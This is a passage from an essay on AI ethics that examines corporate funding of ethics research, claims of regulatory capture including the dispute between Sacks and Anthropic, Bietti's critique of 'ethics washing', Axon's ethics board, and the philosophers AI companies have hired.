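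Ochigame's larger claim is that "a corporate lobby" created the field of AI ethics. The book by Phan and colleagues reprints the article, but their introduction gives a more complicated history. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard published an influential study of racial discrimination in online advertising in 2013. American civil-rights groups issued principles for "big data" in 2014, the same year that researchers held a workshop on fairness in machine learning. All this came before the Partnership. Companies were also involved early, since Microsoft employed some of the first researchers on algorithmic fairness. The history suggests that companies enlarged and redirected a field that others had helped to start.

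Ochigame, who acknowledges that some of the research is useful, interviewed one of the early researchers, Cynthia Dwork, about her work at Microsoft. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame calls this the corporate capture of honest ideas. Another description is that Microsoft paid for research that could make its product less discriminatory. Which description fits better depends on whether Dwork could have pursued a conclusion that Microsoft didn't want, and the interview doesn't show whether she could.

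### What funding can and cannot show

Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, helped pay for the $27 million fund that supported Ito's AI ethics projects. He also funded The Intercept, which published Ochigame's attack on those projects. We therefore cannot predict a work's conclusions just by knowing who paid for it.

Technology companies' research funding is large enough to matter. Parviainen reports that Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, mostly for technical research, though Google's parent company also funded some work on AI ethics there. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich in 2019. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI.

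Totals like these don't show how much of the field is funded by companies. Even a percentage can mislead if it has the wrong denominator. If 30 of a field's 100 professors disclose their funding, and 15 of them have taken money from technology companies, a critic could report 50% by counting only the professors who disclosed, and a defender could report 15% by counting all 100. The true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 70 have taken such money.

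A high share also wouldn't prove that the money had changed anyone's opinion. A former congressional staff member interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* said that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose half of those 100 professors want to ban a technology and half want to improve it, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then gives grants to 40 of those who want to improve it, and each of the 40 now publishes two papers a year. The professors who favour improvement now write 90 of the field's 140 papers, or 64%, although nobody has changed their mind.

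The individual researchers in this example are unbiased, but the literature has shifted towards what the company prefers. Comparing funded and unfunded papers would reveal a difference but could not show whether the grants caused it. Researchers could learn more by following the same scholars before and after they receive grants, or by studying grant programs that choose among qualified applicants by lottery.

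Neither method would easily detect questions people decide not to ask. In a chapter of the book that Phan and colleagues edited, Corinne Cath and Os Keyes reflect on their time as doctoral students in a field that relies on industry money. They argue that companies influenced research less by dictating its content than by setting the limits of acceptable criticism. The chapter draws on only two students' experiences, so it can't establish how common this is, but it shows why a contract that promises academic freedom may not be enough.

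One reason to hold universities responsible as well as individual researchers is that researchers may not notice that a sponsor is using them, as Herzog and colleagues warned, whereas a university can see all its contracts together. The university also decides whether a lecturer's promotion depends on raising money. According to Parviainen, companies often fund universities that employ prominent ethicists instead of paying the ethicists directly. Researchers may find this easier to defend, but it leaves the university with the conflict of interest. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler thinks universities give up their role as critics when they take industry money to study practices at the core of the industry's business.

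Some researchers can refuse such money more easily than others. Phan and colleagues note that Australia's main grant for early-career researchers rejects more than four in five applicants. Researchers who study large AI models need expensive computers, while philosophers need little beyond a salary. The reading group that Day describes doubted that "untainted" money exists and suggested that researchers disclose who funds them. Disclosure would let readers judge individual papers, but it would not fix the shortage of research that no company wants to fund.

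### Influence over regulators

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in early 2024. They define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in a policy that harms the public interest. Under this definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it does no such harm.

The experts described many ways companies try to influence policy, including agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy such as private meetings (13), and influence through academia (10). Companies can set the agenda through in-house ethics, by publishing voluntary safety policies that lawmakers then take as the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues stress that this is not always harmful, since a company's practice may be worth copying.

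Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy. These numbers measure what the experts considered important, not how much influence companies had. The group was small and not randomly selected, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Its members named 14 different goals for regulation, so they could easily disagree about whether a particular law served the public.

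In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Breaches or disputed readings of existing laws were among the most common, as were claims that regulation stifles innovation.

The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but Wei and colleagues would not count many of its cases as capture. A lobbyist who argues that a rule will stifle innovation may be right, or may fail to persuade anyone. The articles also cover events where journalists had good reason to look for lobbying. We therefore cannot infer from the total of 249 how often companies succeed.

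### The charge against Anthropic

Some opponents of AI regulation make the reverse accusation, that companies exaggerate danger to obtain strict rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains that the supposed plan is to frighten the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and freely available models.

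The mechanism is plausible. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, Ochigame makes a similar point from the opposite political direction, suggesting that big companies may prefer mild regulation to none because they can afford specialists to handle it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who don't understand a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes centralised regulation of AI, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

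Anthropic rejected the charge. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company believed in speaking honestly about both risks and benefits. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes his view that AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

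Anthropic could profit from rules that burden its rivals, and investors in startups could profit from having no rules. For this reason, Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture. Since both sides have something to gain, their motives don't settle the dispute, and it is more useful to ask who would bear the cost of the laws a company supports.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the 2025 California law on plans for managing catastrophic risks, and pointed out that it exempted startups and smaller companies that were unlikely to build powerful models. That is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic used this law to crush startups. The law also gave Anthropic little advantage over Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, which according to Anthropic already had similar policies. Sacks could reply that the damage comes from many states passing different laws,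 or that a modest law is a step towards a system of licences, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't rule out either.

If the worry is weak regulation, the same law is more awkward for Anthropic, because the company itself says the law turned existing practice into legal duties. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that big companies might want this, because it would cost them little and force competitors to match them. Anthropic was less enthusiastic about a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei says that the precise tests in that bill would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date. A company that wanted to exclude competitors might have welcomed expensive tests, so this hesitation counts against Sacks's theory. It fits both an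 honest worry about rigid rules and a wish for lenient ones.

Records of private lobbying would help distinguish between these explanations. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Sacks would have a strong case if Anthropic privately asked for lower thresholds that would bring startups under the law, and the critics of voluntary ethics would have one if it asked for weaker penalties or fewer inspections. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals, such as one that let outside inspectors delay its next model, would be evidence against both explanations.

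The effects of a single law could confirm both suspicions if it shielded large companies from competition but failed to protect the public from them. For example, a rule might require every developer to file a safety report costing $2 million a year but give nobody the power to stop a dangerous product. The report would consume 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

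## Bietti's reply, and what an in-house ethicist can achieve

Some people are tempted to give up on ethics altogether because of the failings of in-house ethics. Philip Alston, a human-rights lawyer, joked at a 2018 conference about wanting to "strangle ethics". The legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls this attitude "ethics bashing".

Bietti's 2021 article in the special journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* concludes that companies' internal ethics efforts "largely remain a façade". Bietti reaches this verdict by moral argument and thinks that other critics do too, whether or not they notice. Anyone who says that a company wrongs people by faking ethics is making a moral claim.

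Moral philosophy can also help people choose between policies. Bietti's example is surveillance, which people oppose for different reasons. Someone who thinks it stunts people's development by making them censor themselves might accept some data collection if it opened up opportunities for everyone equally. Someone worried about discrimination would want rules that reduce that harm. But someone who thinks covert watching is disrespectful in itself has reason to ban nearly all of it, even where it harms nobody. People who only say that surveillance "feels creepy" can't tell which of these policies they should support.

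### Three mistakes about ethics

Bietti argues that one of the critics' mistakes is to separate ethics from law. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, asked in 2018 which problems of AI we can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable, democratically made rules. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Bietti objects that people can't write or interpret laws without moral judgement. For instance, a judge who applies a ban on "unfair" business practices has to decide what fairness requires.

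This is true of judges, but it does not refute Nemitz, who asks who should make a rule and what should happen to those who break it. Someone can accept Dworkin's whole theory and still want the rules on face recognition in a statute instead of a company code. Bietti also believes that morality requires effective laws and strong outside checks on companies, so she and Nemitz disagree less about policy than about the nature of law.

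Another mistake is to equate ethics with self-interested politics, as an onlooker might have done when industry members of the AI HLEG pressed for the removal of "red lines" from the EU's guidelines. Thomas Metzinger's argument for the red lines was also ethics, and the complaint about their removal depends on that argument.

The last mistake is to contrast a narrow "ethics" with a broader "justice", as researchers did at the 2019 FAccT conference. Bietti replies that any ethics worth the name already includes concerns such as inequality and exploitation. This is partly a dispute about words, since a campaigner who prefers to speak of justice may want the same reforms as Bietti.

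In the abstract of an earlier version, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020), the list of misunderstandings includes opposing philosophy to political representation and social organising, but not to law and justice. Both versions reject the idea that moral philosophy is an "ivory tower" exercise with no practical use.

### Bietti's case against corporate ethics

Bietti makes three moral arguments against in-house ethics, about its results, its worth as inquiry and its effect on the public's imagination.

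The argument about instrumental value, or results, is that ethicists can do little good while their employer pays them and makes the final decision. Apple barred its resident philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. An in-house ethicist can advise on a product launch but can hardly initiate strict limits on the data the company depends on. Bietti attributes IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop selling general-purpose face recognition to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not to IBM's ethics process.

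Bietti moves too quickly from the purpose of in-house ethics work to its effects. A carmaker may fit better brakes mainly to avoid lawsuits, but the brakes still save lives. Bietti's argument is strongest where the company's interests conflict with the public's, because the company then decides which to put first.

Bietti's argument about intrinsic value is that ethical inquiry loses much of its worth as inquiry when an employer limits the questions a philosopher may ask. For example, a company might let an in-house philosopher help make a face-recognition system as accurate for Black people as for white people, but forbid them to ask whether the police should have the system at all. Bietti does not question the motives of in-house philosophers, many of whom hope to do good.

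However, all professional ethics has limits. A hospital ethicist can think seriously about consent to organ donation without asking whether the hospital should exist. A limit does more damage when it excludes something the answer depends on. Face recognition is such a case, because a more accurate system could help the police track peaceful protesters.

Bietti argues that even ethics programmes that do some good can make a disputed practice seem settled and leave the public unable to picture stronger remedies. Bietti's example is the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook created to rule on whether controversial posts should stay online. Bietti expects the board to draw attention to individual posts and away from the algorithms that choose what people see in their News Feed. It might also shield Facebook from courts and legislators.

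The board did not distract European legislators for long. In 2022, two years after it started taking cases, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation algorithms. The United States has no comparable federal law, but we can't blame the board for that, because the country's constitutional protection of speech makes such a law harder to pass. Researchers could test directly whether the board distracts the public by telling half of a group about it, then asking everyone to suggest remedies for online misinformation. If the half who were told proposed fewer changes to the algorithms, Bietti would have good evidence.

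### What ethics staff and boards have changed

Google's best-known attempt at an ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), ended before it could advise on anything. Google announced the council in late March 2019 (not May, as Bietti writes) and scrapped it about a week later. A petition signed by 2,556 Google workers had demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, for opposing LGBT rights. The affair shows that ordinary employees can sometimes change what a company does by acting together, though it can't show whether the council's advice would have mattered.

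Interview studies give a better idea of what ethics staff do from day to day. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people working on ethics in the technology sector. They call these employees "ethics owners" because "owning" a project, in company usage, means being responsible for it, often across several divisions. Metcalf and colleagues found that the commitment to ethics risked being absorbed into three older commitments of the industry: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. These might lead a company to trust its own talented staff over outsiders, look for a technical fix to every problem, and do only as much good as the market rewards.

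Sanna Ali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Companies' ethics policies were only loosely connected to their practices. The workers had little formal authority and depended on personal influence. They struggled to get attention when teams were rushing to launch a product, and they could seldom show ethical progress in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

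These studies explain why ethics work inside companies is fragile, but they don't measure its effect on products. Ethics staff may blame managers for failures that were partly their own, or may not know which of their suggestions others later adopted. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* still acknowledges that individuals can prompt change in a company. In Kim's more recent interviews, employers' programmes were a main source of ethical guidance for technology professionals. These findings suggest a benefit that Bietti overlooks, since an engineer who learns to ask who a product might hurt can take that habit to the next job.

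The hardest case for Bietti is the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019 the board, whose members came from outside the company, advised Axon not to put face recognition on its cameras. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. The board had persuaded the company to hold back a product within its main business, which is more than one would expect from Bietti's argument about results. As Bietti notes, the board also recognised that the technology needed public oversight, so it did not present its advice as a substitute for law.

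The board had less success with drones. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned in protest. Axon paused the project amid the outcry, so the resignations may have had more effect than the vote.

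The decision on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that match faces against a watch list. Axon presented this as early research, not a product launch. Axon had followed the board's advice for about six years, which benefited people whom police cameras would otherwise have identified. But the company could end the restriction when it wished, which it could not have done if the restriction were a law.

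### The philosophers whom AI companies hired

AI companies now employ more philosophers. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) reports that companies sometimes make offers to students before they graduate. The companies want philosophers to help shape how AI models reason and communicate, and to help keep the models from manipulating people.

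The most detailed account of these jobs is *Thinkers Into Hinkers?* (2026), by the critic H. Mustafa Akyol. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell leads the team responsible for Claude's "constitution", a document that sets out how the AI model should behave. Google DeepMind's philosophers include Iason Gabriel, who leads its work on AI morality, and Henry Shevlin, hired to study consciousness and moral responsibility, according to InternetUA's *Етика за мільйони* (2026). Several of the philosophers gave up tenured university posts. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the company consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" about ChatGPT's principles, which is a much smaller commitment than hiring them.

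Askell's team can affect a product more directly than the ethics staff in the older studies could. Those employees had to persuade a product manager, whereas Anthropic uses the team's document to shape Claude. *How political blinders hinder thought*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a leaked version of the document, quotes someone at OpenAI as saying that OpenAI's equivalent mostly told its models what to do, while Anthropic's also tried to explain why. Explaining why involves finding good reasons for a rule, which philosophers are trained to do.

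Philosophers can influence a model's character without influencing the company, though. Anthropic must also decide whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it and which governments may buy it. As Akyol says, nobody outside these teams can see what the philosophers do, so we don't know whether an objection from one of them has ever delayed a release. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some critics suspect the hiring is "ethics-washing". That charge would be fair if a company said its philosophers restrained it when they only worked on its chatbot's character.

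Askell describes the work as more than public relations or product design. In an interview excerpted by Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, Askell said the company had treated Claude's character from the start as a matter of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The aim was for Claude to behave as anyone in its position ideally would. What that involves is a broad moral question, and working on it could have the intrinsic value that Bietti finds missing from corporate ethics. That depends on whether the team is also allowed to ask if Claude should be in that position at all, for example as a companion to lonely teenagers or an adviser to an army.

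Google DeepMind has also begun to publish wide-ranging essays through its new DeepMind Institute. One evaluates eleven policies for an economy disrupted by AI, and another, by the philosopher Stephen Cave, argues for a humble and pragmatic utopianism. The institute's founders assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, is near. The range of topics suggests that the company doesn't confine its writers to product design, though an essay arguing that Google should stop building AGI would be stronger evidence of their freedom.

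Akyol worries more about how daily work in a company affects philosophers' thinking than about who pays them. A "thinker" asks whether a framework is justified, while a "hinker" helps to implement it more efficiently. Companies find the hinker's work easier to reward because they can turn it into audits, checklists and performance targets. Over time, a philosopher may become very good at complying with requirements and stop asking who chose them. Akyol presents this as a risk and does not accuse any particular philosopher of it.

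The objection applies better to an auditor than to the author of a constitution. Someone who drafts the rules for Claude has to decide why it should follow these rules instead of others, which is what Akyol's thinker does. The danger probably grows once the document exists and most of the work is applying and updating it. If later revisions only add detail and never reopen a basic assumption, Akyol's worry may look more justified to outsiders.

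The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that philosophers work for a company while holding a secure university post, with the right to publish and dissent. This would address the career risks that ethics staff described, because a philosopher with a permanent chair could resign from the company and still have a job. It would also rule out restrictions like those Apple placed on Cohen. Akyol replies that even a philosopher with complete job security can slip into a narrower way of thinking. That is possible, but under Floridi's proposal the philosopher would still have academic colleagues who could point it out.

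### Whether ethics invites its own misuse

Bietti's view that ethics is valuable raises the question of why companies have found it so easy to misuse. Gijs van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees that critics shouldn't confuse ethics with companies' use of it, but thinks the discipline's focus on general principles has made it a poor defence against powerful companies. For example, one academic paper merged six lists of AI principles into a single framework and added one of its own, but a company can endorse such a list without changing anything it does.

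Van Maanen prefers to start from particular problems, and draws on a 1970s American commission on research with human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed about what to do in a specific case and disagreed only about the moral reasoning behind their decisions. Van Maanen wants ethicists to "politicise" data ethics by studying a technology and the politics around it closely, comparing it with similar cases, and admitting that companies may exploit ethicists' research.

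Axon's board offers some support for this approach. It advised on named products, so everyone could see when the company went against its advice, which is much harder to see with a principle such as fairness. But the board split over the drones, so starting from cases doesn't guarantee agreement. A company can also control which cases its ethicists see.

Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) attacks principles more harshly. Like Green, Munn complains that they are vague and unenforced, and adds that the industry and its engineering schools largely ignore ethics. Van Maanen mentions some evidence for this, a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on how software engineers behaved. Björn Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) takes the other side. Calling all guidelines useless is too strong, because several requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines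 became legal duties even though the guidelines carried no penalties.

Despite its title, Munn's paper is not clearly an example of ethics bashing. Munn criticizes lists of principles and recommends "AI justice" instead, which is itself a moral idea. Daniela Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, likewise complains that technology companies replace law with self-regulation and make moral questions look like "an esoteric doctrine" for specialists. Bietti could agree with this criticism, since Tafani objects to a distorted picture of ethics.

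Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sees a different danger in criticism of the industry, which he calls "us-washing", where people condemn AI to avoid facing their own faults. He warns against it in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), which also compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Harcourt recalls a note taped to a station cash register that told staff to smile when giving change. He argues that a society that already ordered its workers to be friendly should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that imitate sympathy, and that consumers share the blame because they like being served this way.

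This is a useful warning against self-righteousness, but it spreads the blame too evenly. A manager wrote the note on the cash register, and the passengers could only take their change. Similarly, someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot has far less control over its design than the company that trained it.

The most recent work that might count as ethics bashing is *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, an August 2026 newsletter by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney. Bender also wrote the disputed language-model paper with Timnit Gebru. Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject the "untenable middle ground" of people who admit that the technology does harm but still want room for its ethical use. They say these people tend to take criticism of AI as a personal attack, or believe they alone know how to use it safely. Bender and Muldowney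 recommend distinguishing between the many technologies sold as "AI", so that someone who uses software to read scanned text need not also defend chatbots.

The newsletter asks readers to carry out a "values examination", in which they consider which need they are trying to meet, how else they could meet it, and whether the benefit outweighs the ethical problems. Bietti calls for this kind of moral inquiry, so the newsletter is not ethics bashing, even though it puts "ethical" in quotation marks.

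The newsletter has a different weakness, because Bender and Muldowney partly decide the result of the examination in advance. Suppose a blind person uses a chatbot to describe family photographs. They would rightly ask whether the descriptions are accurate and whether another tool could provide them with less harm to other people. But the answers might favour the chatbot, and that person would then be taking the middle position that Bender and Muldowney call untenable.
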